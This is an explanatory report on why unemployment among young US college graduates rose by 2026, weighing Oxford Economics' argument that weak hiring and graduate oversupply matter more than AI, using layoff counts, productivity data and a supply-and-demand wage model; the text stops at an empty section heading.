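# Oxford Economics on graduate oversupply, AI and weak entry-level hiring

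## What is happening to new graduates in the job market

The unemployment rate for young college graduates in the United States was two percentage points higher in March 2026 than in March 2019, before the pandemic. It is now also higher than the rate for workers in general, though for decades it was usually lower. Some economists attribute this to generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, which can do much of the routine writing and analysis that companies used to give to junior staff. Others point to remote work. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that a weak job market and a growing number of graduates mattered more than AI. People making these arguments often use different statistics that are easy to confuse.

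### Who counts as a recent graduate

The most widely quoted figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of the regional banks in the US central banking system. It defines a recent graduate as anyone aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, so it includes a 27-year-old who graduated five years ago but excludes a 35-year-old who graduated last spring. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment* that the bank leaves out people still enrolled in school, adjusts for seasonal changes and publishes three-month averages.

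NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes two job seekers whom studies of graduates would count differently. One, aged 21, finished an engineering degree at Georgia Tech in May and had sent about 450 applications without an offer. The other, aged 25, had a new master's degree in communications and had applied for more than 500 jobs. The engineer is too young for the New York Fed's count. The 25-year-old falls within it, but would be excluded from any study limited to people whose highest degree is a bachelor's.

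### Unemployment, underemployment, openings, hiring and layoffs

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or actively looking for work who have no job. People who have no job and are not looking for one are outside the labor force and do not affect the rate. To count as looking in the official measure, a person generally must have actively searched within the previous four weeks. That rule matters for people who have just left college, some of whom are moving house or have not yet begun to apply. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching for one, which raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points.

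Underemployed graduates have jobs, but ones that do not usually require a degree. The New York Fed identifies these jobs using a US Department of Labor survey on the education each occupation needs. Its measure does not consider pay or job satisfaction, and the bank cautions that such work is not necessarily unskilled or badly paid. The threshold is a bachelor's degree, so someone with a doctorate in a job that calls for a bachelor's does not count as underemployed.

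Three further measures describe what employers do:

- **Job openings** are positions that employers are trying to fill at a given moment.
- **Hires** are the people who actually start work during a month.
- **Layoffs** are job losses that the employer initiates. They form one part of separations, which also include people who quit or retire.

Vacancies, hiring and layoffs can move independently. An employer may advertise a post for months without filling it, or cut hiring to almost nothing without dismissing anyone. Fairlie and Wu note that firms may respond to a new technology by hiring less before they lay anyone off. People who already have jobs may hardly notice such a change, but it makes a first job harder to find. Economists therefore also track the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who move into work in a given month, and the separation rate, the share of employed people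 who leave or lose their jobs.

A small example shows why these other measures are needed alongside the unemployment rate. Suppose a town has 1,000 graduates in its labor force. Of these, 960 have jobs and 40 are looking, so the unemployment rate is 4%. In a normal year, 100 employed graduates retire or move away, employers post 100 openings to replace them, and 100 new graduates start looking. The rate stays at 4%.

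Now suppose 120 new graduates arrive instead of 100. Employers post the same 100 openings, fill every one and lay off nobody. Employment stays at 960 graduates, but another 60 are now looking for work, so unemployment rises to 5.9% of the labor force of 1,020.

The same result can also come about if the usual 100 new graduates arrive but only 80 of the employed leave, because people are holding on to their jobs. Employers then need only 80 replacements. Again nobody has lost a job, 960 people are in work and 60 are looking, and the unemployment rate is 5.9%. An economist could not tell from that rate alone whether the town had too many graduates or too little hiring.

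Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet the overall unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. The payroll count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and neither can substitute for the other.

### The figures for 2026

The unemployment rate for recent graduates rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026). The bank's web page lists unemployment of about 5.7% and underemployment of 41.5% for the first quarter of 2026 as a whole. NPR reported 5.7% unemployment for June.

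Unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2% in the latest quarter, the third of 2026, its lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Underemployment edged up to 42.5%. The two changes could be connected, since an unemployed graduate who gives up waiting for an analyst job and works in a shop instead becomes underemployed. The quarterly rates do not track individuals, so they cannot show whether this happened.

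In early 2026, recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate (5.6%) than all workers aged 16 to 65 (4.2%), but a lower one than people aged 22 to 27 without a degree (7.2%), according to Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. The overall rate has barely changed since, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the official figure at 4.2% for September in *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026* (2026). With recent graduates at about 5%, the gap between them and workers overall was about one point by the autumn, down from 1.4 points early in the year. This comparison is approximate because the official rate and the New York Fed's cover slightly different groups.

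It is fairly new for recent graduates to have a higher unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole. In mid-2010, after the financial crisis, their rate was around 7%, while the overall rate was close to 10%. Olson found that this advantage had disappeared by February 2019, based on a 12-month average, and has not returned. The gap stayed small at first. Zahn (2026) noted in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*, written for ABC News, that the two rates were still nearly identical in 2022.

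New graduates are hard to compare with all workers, because most workers are older and have years of experience. Among people of the same age, a degree still goes with lower unemployment, and with much lower unemployment later on. Americans aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree had an unemployment rate of 2.8% in April 2026. The trouble is concentrated among graduates early in their careers.

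The gap in unemployment between young graduates and others their age can shrink even if nothing has changed for graduates. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an analysis from Indiana University, attributes much of the narrowing to young people without degrees, whose participation in the labor force has shifted over the long run. If people who would have struggled to find work stop looking, they no longer count as unemployed, and their group's unemployment rate falls. This is a reason to be careful with the gap, but it does not explain the rise in graduates' own unemployment rate since 2019.

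Ember's *New York Times* article, *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*, called spring 2026 the worst job market for young degree holders since the depths of the pandemic. But the economics blog Conversable Economist, in *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), saw a real change but no "job apocalypse" in the same New York Fed series. Both descriptions fit an unemployment rate that is high for this group by recent standards and still leaves about 19 in 20 of those who want work with a job of some kind.

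### Why published rates differ

Published unemployment rates for young graduates seem to contradict each other. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reported Fairlie and Wu's rate of 7.3% for summer 2026, when the New York Fed's rate was 5.2%. The trade publication HR Dive cited official data with a rate of 9.7%, while CBS News gave 3.7% in its coverage of New York Fed research on remote work. The table shows the group and period each rate covers.

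| Where the figure appears | Who is in the group | Period | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed series, in *College graduate unemployment eases* | Ages 22 to 27, bachelor's or higher, not in school | Third quarter of 2026, seasonally adjusted | 5.2% |
| Fairlie and Wu, in TechSpot | Ages 22 to 25, bachelor's as highest degree, not in school | Summer 2026 | 7.3% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, in HR Dive | Ages 20 to 24, bachelor's degree | September 2025 | 9.7% |
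| New York Fed remote-work research, in CBS News | College graduates under 29 | Average of 2022 to 2025 | 3.7% |

Age accounts for some of the spread. A group that stops at 24 consists largely of people looking for their first permanent job, while one that runs to 28 includes many who settled into work years ago. The season matters at least as much. Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because each new class starts looking at about the same time. That increase is almost as large as the difference between their 7.3% and the New York Fed's 5.2%. Comparing a summer figure with a spring or seasonally adjusted one could therefore give the false impression that the market had collapsed.

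The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. The New York Fed's rate rose by 2.0 points between March 2019 and March 2026. *What is really happening to jobs?* (Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, 2026), a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, measures an increase of 1.6 points from early 2023. For graduates under 29, the average rate rose by only 0.6 points, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. When a study attributes a share of "the rise" to a particular cause, the share refers to whichever of these increases the study examines.

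Rates from different studies are not directly comparable. It is safer to compare each rate with earlier values from the same series, for the same ages and months of the year.

### AI exposure and the competing explanations

Research on AI and jobs also relies on a measure called AI exposure, which scores an occupation by how much of its work current AI could do, or by how much of that work people already use AI for. Software development scores high and home health care scores low. A high score does not by itself mean that anyone has lost a job, since AI may help workers as well as replace them.

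Researchers use such scores to study whether young people have fared worse in exposed work than elsewhere, though not always in the same way. Stanford's study of payroll records sorts occupations into fifths by exposure and follows workers aged 22 to 25. A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), scores each industry within each state and counts how many people aged 22 to 24 get hired.

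Neither approach measures unemployment, so their results need not match the unemployment figures. TechSpot points out that companies could cut junior hiring in an exposed field without raising graduate unemployment, if the people they turned away found work elsewhere. Some of the damage might then appear as underemployment or lower pay, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

Four explanations for the graduates' difficulties recur in the research and the press, and more than one of them may be true at once:

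- **More graduates.** The market-research firm IBISWorld, in *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* (2026), points to the growing number of people with degrees, who may now outnumber the jobs that employers want graduates for.
- **Less hiring.** The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* (2026) that employers in all kinds of industries are hiring less while workers hold on to the jobs they have, which leaves few ways in for newcomers.
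- **AI doing junior work.** Mahoney and colleagues describe the concern that employers need fewer beginners because AI can now largely do the routine research, analysis and writing that junior roles often involve.
- **Remote work.** The New York Fed's researchers, as CBS News reported, argue that managers find it harder to train inexperienced people from a distance and so may prefer not to hire them onto scattered teams.

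## What Oxford Economics argued in January 2026

In a briefing of January 7, 2026, Oxford Economics used two of these explanations, less hiring and more graduates, to argue against a third, that AI is doing junior work. The briefing, by Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, was mainly about whether AI was already eliminating jobs across the advanced economies. It discussed graduates because others had cited their rising unemployment as evidence of such losses.

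Oxford Economics' short summary, *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), is publicly available. Journalists who covered the full text have reported the details. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* gives the fullest account, and ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI* includes long quotations. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the briefing for Fortune in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*.

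### The chain of claims

| Subject | In the public summary | In press accounts of the full text |
|---|---|---|
| AI and jobs overall | Firms do not seem to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, despite anecdotes from vulnerable sectors | Change will probably be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" |
| Layoffs | More firms blame AI, but they cite traditional reasons far more often | AI accounted for 4.5% of announced US cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, and firms probably overstate it |
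| Graduate unemployment | It rose most where labor markets were softest | The US rate peaked at 5.5% in March 2025, then fell to about 4.9% by August |
| Number of graduates | Growing numbers "may have contributed", particularly in the eurozone | The share of young people with degrees has risen since 2019 |
| Productivity | Growth should be accelerating if AI were replacing labor at scale, and generally it is not | Growth has been "weak and volatile" in the US, Japan, the eurozone and the UK |
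| Outlook | AI will probably not push unemployment up heavily in the next few years, though this could change quickly | AI use at large US firms has leveled off or declined |

The claims about layoffs and productivity support the general conclusion that AI is not replacing many workers. The claims about graduates address an apparent exception, which needs another explanation if AI is not the cause. Recent graduates' unemployment rate had risen from 3.9% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 5.5% in March 2025. Unemployment had also risen most in professional and technical services, where junior staff do a lot of writing and analysis.

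Oxford Economics relied mainly on timing and comparisons. The graduates' rate fell after March 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a growing AI shock. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the firm also thought that any change in how new graduates fared relative to other graduates had begun before generative AI was widespread. It saw past downturns and current differences between countries as signs that graduates were suffering from an ordinary weak job market.

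The fall in the New York Fed's rate that Oxford Economics cited did not last. By March 2026 the rate was 5.6%, slightly above the peak of a year earlier, before it eased to 5.2% in the third quarter. A fall of a few months was weak evidence against an effect from AI, and the later rise is equally weak evidence for one, because hiring across the economy could have caused either.

The firm also gave reasons to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. After its customer service got worse, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, planned to reverse some of the 700 job cuts it had linked to AI. Saving time on one task also does little for a company if the work then waits at the next stage, and reorganizing the stages can take years. The firm used recruitment as an example. If AI helps applicants send more applications and employers screen them faster, the result may only be more applications from people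 who do not suit the job.

### From "may have contributed" to "supply glut"

Oxford Economics mentioned the growing number of graduates in only half a sentence of its public summary. After observing that graduate unemployment rose most in the softest labor markets, the firm added that "increasing numbers of newly qualified graduates may have contributed to the rise too". It offered this as a possible addition to its main explanation. The rest of the sentence singles out the eurozone, so the claim is weakest for the United States.

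MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East similarly reported that more graduates were entering the market as vacancies declined, which made graduate unemployment more sensitive to a slowdown in hiring.

In Lichtenberg's version, the firm pointed to a "supply glut" of degree-holders as a "more probable culprit" than AI. That is a much stronger claim than the public summary makes, since the summary does not use the phrase "supply glut" or rank supply above AI. The same sentence in Fortune describes the rise in graduate unemployment as "cyclical rather than structural", which does not fit well with a glut. Cyclical unemployment goes away when the economy recovers, whereas a lasting surplus of people with degrees would be a structural problem.

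Fortune also reports that the share of young Americans with a university education reached 35% "by 2019", but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says it rose from 32% to 35% since 2019. The date matters because growth that had ended by 2019 would poorly explain unemployment that rose after 2022.

The two causes can occur together. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 graduates in its labor force, unemployment rose from 4% to 5.9% when 20 extra graduates arrived. It rose by the same amount when 20 fewer than usual retired or moved away, which left employers with 20 fewer jobs to fill. If both happen in the same year, the labor force grows to 1,040 while employment stays at 960. That leaves 80 graduates looking for work, an unemployment rate of 7.7%. AI could be adding to unemployment in the town as well.

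### The layoff test

To judge how often people lose their jobs because of AI, Oxford Economics used a monthly count of job cuts announced by US employers, sorted by the reason given. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) lists 1,170,821 cuts from January to November 2025. Employers blamed AI for 54,694 of them and market or economic conditions for 245,086, more than four times as many. Oxford Economics put AI's share at 4.5%, while the published totals give 4.7%, a difference too small to affect the argument.

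AI's share of job cuts depends on how many were made for other reasons. The largest reason in 2025 was the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government, with 293,753 cuts. Without those cuts, which have little to do with how companies use AI, AI's share rises to 6.2%, which is still small.

The firm then compared the AI figure with all job losses. In a typical month, 1.5 to 1.8 million American workers lose their jobs. Cuts blamed on AI averaged about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of that. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the monthly total covers people who actually lost jobs, while Challenger counts only announced cuts. All announced cuts came to about 6% or 7% of job losses in those 11 months. For most of the other losses, no employer announced a reason, so AI's share among them could be higher or lower.

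The firm thinks even the announced figure may be too high. Its briefing, quoted by ITPro, argues that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or overhiring. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that headlines attribute job cuts to AI, but the companies themselves often say only that they expect AI to cover the work in future. Cappelli also described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to please the stock market and never carried out.

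Oxford Economics presented this as a suspicion, and it is a reasonable one. But companies can also have reasons not to mention AI. Amazon said it was cutting 14,000 jobs to reduce bureaucracy, and the software company Atlassian denied that AI had anything to do with cuts in its customer service. A company worried about how its staff or customers will react may prefer such explanations, whether or not they are complete. Nobody can say how much companies overstate or understate AI's role without checking what happened to the work after the cuts.

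The layoff test has a more basic weakness for new graduates, which is that it misses cuts in hiring. If an accounting firm that usually takes on 200 trainees a year takes 120 this year because AI now drafts much of what trainees used to write, 80 people will have to look elsewhere. But the firm has laid off nobody and announced no job cuts, so it adds nothing to Challenger's count. The same would be true if the firm had cut its intake because clients were spending less.

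Layoffs do not seem to have been the graduates' main problem. Matthew Martin, a senior US economist at Oxford Economics, said in 2025 that recent graduates who had found jobs were not losing them at higher rates than other workers. Challenger also collects hiring plans, and by November 2025 employers had announced 497,151 hires, the fewest for that period since 2010. But about three-quarters of these were seasonal jobs, so the total is a poor measure of openings for graduates.

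### What the 2026 layoff figures show

The same calculation gives a different result a year later. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the total number of announced cuts through November. The AI figure comes from Challenger data that the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced job cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
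| Cuts that employers blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share of announced cuts | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| Monthly AI cuts, compared with all US layoffs in a month | About 0.3% | About 0.8% |

AI's share of announced cuts rose for two reasons. Employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many cuts as in 2025, and they announced 41% fewer cuts overall, largely because the wave of federal layoffs ended. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%, still well over double its 2025 share.

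The monthly number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* records that AI was the leading reason in March, with 15,341 cuts, a quarter of the total. Employers blamed it for only about 1,300 in October, then 20,992 in November. A few big announcements can account for much of a month's total, and some concern cuts that are years away. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网 links the plan to automation. Cappelli's warning about what companies only expect applies here too.

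Technology firms had dominated earlier layoff announcements, but in November consumer-goods makers and insurers were citing AI as well, as Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm noted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Atlassian has reversed its position, and 中财网 now lists it among the companies that blamed AI for large layoffs in 2026.

The evidence is now weaker for the January claim that employers cite traditional reasons for job cuts far more often than AI. In November, employers attributed 28% of cuts to AI and about a third to market and economic conditions. The rest of the argument holds up better, since cuts blamed on AI are still under 1% of all layoffs. The firm doubted that AI would push up the national unemployment rate, and it has not done so, with the rate still at about 4% in November.

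If companies exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, as Oxford Economics suspected, some of the increase may come from more companies using AI as an excuse. But the firm used the low count of job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 as evidence that AI was not eliminating many jobs, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the count when it is high.

### The productivity test

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. If ten people write 100 reports a week and AI replaces one of them without reducing the total, the remaining nine produce about 11 each instead of ten. Replacing workers with AI on a large scale should therefore make productivity grow faster across the economy. Oxford Economics looked for such an acceleration and generally did not find one. It attributed an earlier burst of US productivity growth to companies making better use of staff they had kept through the pandemic, and the slower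 growth since then to the business cycle.

One day after the briefing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) showed US productivity growing at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. A government shutdown had delayed the data. *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, linked the jump to heavy investment in AI. The Bureau later raised the figure to 5.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated.

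One quarter's figure means little, because an annual rate shows what three months' change would amount to if it continued for a year. Productivity growth then fell to 1.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. It recovered to 2.1% in the second quarter and 3.6% in the third, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

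Productivity growth has been faster since late 2019 than it was from 2007 to 2019, but it is ordinary by postwar standards. It has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.1% since 1947. It also has not clearly sped up as AI has improved. In the business sector as a whole, which includes farms, yearly growth was 3.2% at the start of 2024 and 2.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

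The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* was more positive, putting the underlying trend in US productivity growth at 2.5%, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. It said there was a growing case that another revival had begun, and described AI adoption as rising but still limited. US productivity growth is therefore no longer weak, but the figures do not show the surge that mass replacement of workers would produce.

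Even a surge in productivity would not settle the matter. The bureau lists many influences on productivity, including investment, how fully companies use their capacity, how they organize work and the skills of their staff. If companies stopped hiring beginners for any reason, the average worker would become more experienced, and output per hour could rise without AI.

The test is also far too insensitive to detect a problem confined to new graduates. Oxford Economics estimated in 2025 that they make up about 5% of the US labor force. Suppose AI caused the whole two-point rise in their unemployment rate between 2019 and early 2026 by taking over their work, with no loss of output. Two percent of 5% is 0.1% of the labor force, so national output per hour would be only about 0.1% higher after seven years. The bureau's latest revision to a single quarter's productivity growth, from an annual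 rate of 1.4% to 2.1%, raised the level of productivity by more than that.

The productivity figures are therefore decent evidence that AI is not replacing workers throughout the economy, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it is replacing junior staff.

### Cutting wages to pay for AI

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had found that unemployment rose more in sectors where more people reported using AI and where AI appeared to save more time, which seemed to count against Oxford Economics' argument. Oxford Economics accepted that AI spending might be causing some of the job losses, but explained differently how it did so.

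Oxford Economics argued that the companies with the most to gain from AI have the strongest reason to try it, but must find the money to do so. In a passage quoted by ITPro, the firm suggested that they may need to spend less on other things, including wages. For example, a company might raise its yearly AI spending by $500,000 without raising its total budget. If each new graduate costs $100,000 a year, it could pay for the software by hiring five fewer, even if the AI did none of the work they would have done.

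The difference hardly matters to the five graduates, because in both cases they would have had jobs without AI. It matters more for future hiring, because a company that has automated the work may never need those positions again, while one that is paying for an experiment could restore them if the experiment fails or the software gets cheaper.

The explanation also limits what the productivity test can show. When a company cuts staff to pay for AI that does not yet do their work, its output may fall along with its hours, so output per hour may not rise even if many people lose their jobs. Oxford Economics could therefore be right that AI was not replacing workers at scale, even if AI is causing more job losses than the productivity figures suggest.

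Where companies cut jobs could help distinguish the two accounts. If AI is taking over the work, the cuts should be concentrated in tasks it does well. If companies are diverting their budgets to AI, the cuts should also reach jobs it cannot do, mainly at companies spending heavily on it. The St. Louis finding, which compares whole sectors, is consistent with both. Oxford Economics presented its explanation as a possibility, and neither the summary nor the press accounts show how often companies have diverted budgets this way.

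### What the firm said before and after

About seven months earlier, Oxford Economics had taken AI's effect on graduates more seriously. *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025), a briefing of May 27, 2025, attributed rising graduate unemployment to structural shifts in tech hiring and the growing impact of AI. The firm considered the primary cause to be the change in tech hiring "amid strong labor supply growth". It thought some of that change was a return to normal after a hiring boom, but it also saw signs that AI was displacing entry-level jobs at higher rates.

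In Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work*, Martin, who wrote that briefing, called it "some of the first evidence" that AI is eliminating entry-level office jobs. Martin was more cautious in CBS News' *Rising number of college grads are unemployed, new research shows*, saying the likely causes were AI and employers holding down costs, "a bit of both".

Oversupply was much more prominent in this earlier briefing than in the January summary. CBS News quotes a passage about "an oversupply of recent graduates in fields where business demand has waned", above all computer science. The passage describes a surplus of graduates in those fields, not in the country as a whole. Fortune's "supply glut" sounds more like the 2025 argument than the one the firm summarized in January.

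Two figures from the 2025 coverage need correcting. CBS News reported that unemployed recent graduates accounted for "12% of an 85% rise in the national unemployment rate since mid-2023". NewsNation reported in *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds* that graduates contributed 12% "to the 85% rise". Neither figure appears in the firm's public summary, and an 85% rise is impossible because it would mean that unemployment had climbed to 4.2% from about 2.3%, when the rate in mid-2023 was around 3.5%.

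Reporters most likely misread 85 basis points, which is 0.85 percentage points and roughly matches the actual rise in unemployment. On that reading, recent graduates accounted for 12% of the increase, or about 0.1 points. That is more than their 5% share of the labor force, but most of the increase came from other people.

Martin also told CBS News that people with degrees had higher unemployment than the national average for the first time in 45 years of data. This was true only of recent graduates, and it was not the first time. As Fortune (2025) pointed out, New York Fed data show that their unemployment rate was above the overall rate in December 2014, at 5.6% against 5.5%. The rate for graduates of all ages has stayed well below the overall rate for at least 35 years.

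Between May 2025 and January 2026 the firm changed its view of why graduates were struggling. It had called the problem mainly structural and seen signs of AI displacement, but by January it called the problem cyclical and doubted that the evidence showed an effect from AI. Graduate supply, previously a central part of the explanation, was now something that "may have contributed". The firm had reasons to change its view, since the graduates' unemployment rate had come down from its peak and the January briefing compared several economies, while the earlier one had concentrated on the United States and its tech industry. But the January summary does not mention the earlier findings, so readers cannot tell whether the firm had come to think the signs of AI displacement were mistaken or merely too small to matter.

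In its next briefing on the subject, *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026), published on March 19, Oxford Economics took the same position as in January. It called mass unemployment caused by AI "improbable" and argued that this would require AI to bring huge productivity gains and mainly replace workers instead of helping them. It added that governments and central banks would probably respond to a slump in the job market by cutting interest rates, spending more or lowering taxes. The firm acknowledged that AI might be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies.

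The March summary does not mention graduates, but it affects how to read the productivity test. In January the firm treated the lack of faster productivity growth as a sign that AI was not replacing workers. In March it said there was plenty of evidence that AI was raising productivity by helping people do their jobs better. Both can be true, since gains at individual companies may be too small or too recent to move the national figures. Slow productivity growth would still count against mass replacement, but fast growth could come from AI either replacing workers or helping them. Economists would need employment data for the jobs where people use AI to tell which was happening.

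## Whether there are too many graduates

A country can have too many graduates only relative to something else, usually the number of jobs employers want graduates to do at current salaries. Economists treat this as supply and demand, with pay as the price. Their standard model estimates how much graduate pay should fall as the number of graduates grows. The model also helps distinguish a surplus of graduates from a shortage of jobs.

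### How extra graduates affect pay

The economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy used the model in a 1992 study of American wages from 1963 to 1987. It divides workers into those with a degree and those without, and connects their pay to their numbers:

ln(P) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S)]

- **P** is relative pay, the average graduate wage divided by the average wage of workers without degrees. If graduates earn $30 an hour and others earn $20, P is 1.5 and the graduate wage premium is 50%.
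- **S** is relative supply, the amount of graduate labor divided by the amount of other labor.
- **D** is the relative demand for graduates. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of graduates to other workers that employers would choose if both groups cost the same.
- **σ** (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers use one group in place of the other. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in graduates' relative pay leads employers to use about 2% more graduate labor relative to other labor.
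- **ln** is the natural logarithm. A rise of 0.01 in ln(S) means that S has grown by about 1%.

When demand grows as fast as supply, D and ln(S) rise by the same amount and relative pay does not change. Relative pay falls when supply grows faster, and it falls further if σ is low, because employers then have little use for extra graduates in jobs usually done by non-graduates.

Oxford Economics said in a January briefing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that the share of Americans aged 22 to 27 with a university education had risen from 32% to 35% since 2019. At 32%, there are 32 graduates for every 68 other people, so S is 0.47. At 35%, there are 35 for every 65, so S is 0.54. This three-point rise in the share increases relative supply by 14%, or about 0.13 in logarithms, because the share of graduates grows while the share of non-graduates shrinks.

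With σ at 2 and no change in demand, ln(P) falls by half that amount, 0.067, which means relative pay falls by about 6.5%. A typical full-time worker aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree earned $66,600 in 2022, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Report on the Condition of Education 2025* (2026). If the pay of people without degrees did not change, a 6.5% fall would cost that worker about $4,300 a year.

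The answer depends heavily on σ. Traditional estimates range from 1.4, in Katz and Murphy's study, to 1.7. *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century*, a 2025 Cleveland Fed paper by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, uses 5, following newer research that finds the two groups much easier to substitute for each other. The table applies three values of σ to the briefing's figures for the United States and the eurozone.

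| | US, ages 22 to 27 | Eurozone, ages 25 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a university education | 32% to 35% | 39% to 45% |
| Graduates per 100 other people | 47 to 54 | 64 to 82 |
| Increase in ln(S) | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Fall in relative pay if σ = 1.5 | 8.6% | 15.2% |
| Fall in relative pay if σ = 2 | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Fall in relative pay if σ = 5 | 2.7% | 4.8% |

These figures are calculated as if young people had a labor market of their own. In practice, employers probably see a 24-year-old graduate and a 45-year-old graduate as partial substitutes, so for any given σ the table is likely to overstate the effect. If the two were interchangeable, the total supply of graduates would matter, and a few more young ones would hardly change it.

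### From lower pay to unemployment

If pay adjusted immediately, extra graduates would lower graduate salaries without causing unemployment, because the lower pay would lead employers to hire them.

Salaries usually adjust more slowly than that. Many large employers set one starting salary for a whole intake, and offering this year's recruits less than last year's can cause resentment. Graduates with loans to repay may also hold out for the salary they expected when they enrolled. Until pay adjusts, some graduates will not find the jobs they trained for.

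Suppose 1,000 young people want work, and there are 1,000 jobs for them. At first 320 have degrees and 680 do not, matching the 320 graduate jobs and 680 other jobs on offer. A few years later 350 have degrees and 650 do not. Relative pay and demand have not changed, so employers still want 320 graduates and 680 other workers.

Thirty graduates now have no graduate job to go to. If they take the 30 other jobs that lack applicants, 8.6% of graduates are underemployed. If they all hold out for graduate work, the graduate unemployment rate is 8.6% and the 30 other jobs stay empty. Many would probably hold out at first and then take other work, so a lasting surplus of graduates should appear mainly as underemployment.

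The American share took at least five years to rise by three points, so pay could have adjusted gradually. With σ at 2, graduates' relative pay would have needed to fall by about 1.3% a year to absorb the increase. If other workers' pay was growing by 3% a year, graduate salaries could still have grown by about 1.7% a year, and no employer would have had to cut them. With σ at 5, the relative fall would have been only about 0.5% a year.

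A gradual rise in the number of graduates should therefore cause little unemployment by itself. It could do more harm when hiring suddenly drops, because more people then compete for the remaining openings.

### What a surplus would look like

TechRadar's *Could AI be a scapegoat in layoffs?* summed up part of the January briefing as "More graduates = fewer entry-level job opportunities". This confuses the number of openings with the number of openings per graduate. In the earlier example, when a town had 120 new graduates instead of 100, openings per new graduate fell from 1 to 0.83, but employers still posted 100 openings. They might post more if graduate salaries fell. A fall in the number of openings needs another explanation, such as weak sales or automation.

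The number of graduates in work helps to separate the two causes. In the table, "graduate jobs" means jobs that usually require a degree.

| | Graduates' relative pay | Number in graduate jobs | Graduate unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More graduates, same demand | Falls gradually | Rises, or stays level until pay adjusts | Rises for a time |
| Same number of graduates, weaker demand | Falls gradually | Falls | Rises |

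An oversupply of graduates and weaker demand for them would move pay and unemployment in the same direction, so neither measure can identify the cause. Weaker demand should also reduce the number of graduates in work, but extra supply alone should not. It is therefore hard to blame oversupply for the fall in young workers' employment that Stanford researchers found in payroll records for AI-exposed occupations.

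In household surveys, the share of people aged 22 to 27 who had a job was 10.6 percentage points higher among graduates than among others in 2006, and 10.7 points higher in the first half of 2025, according to InContext. If a growing surplus had left many graduates without any work, this gap should have shrunk. But the comparison counts every kind of job, so it would miss a surplus of graduates who had ended up working in shops and restaurants.

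### The share of young people with degrees

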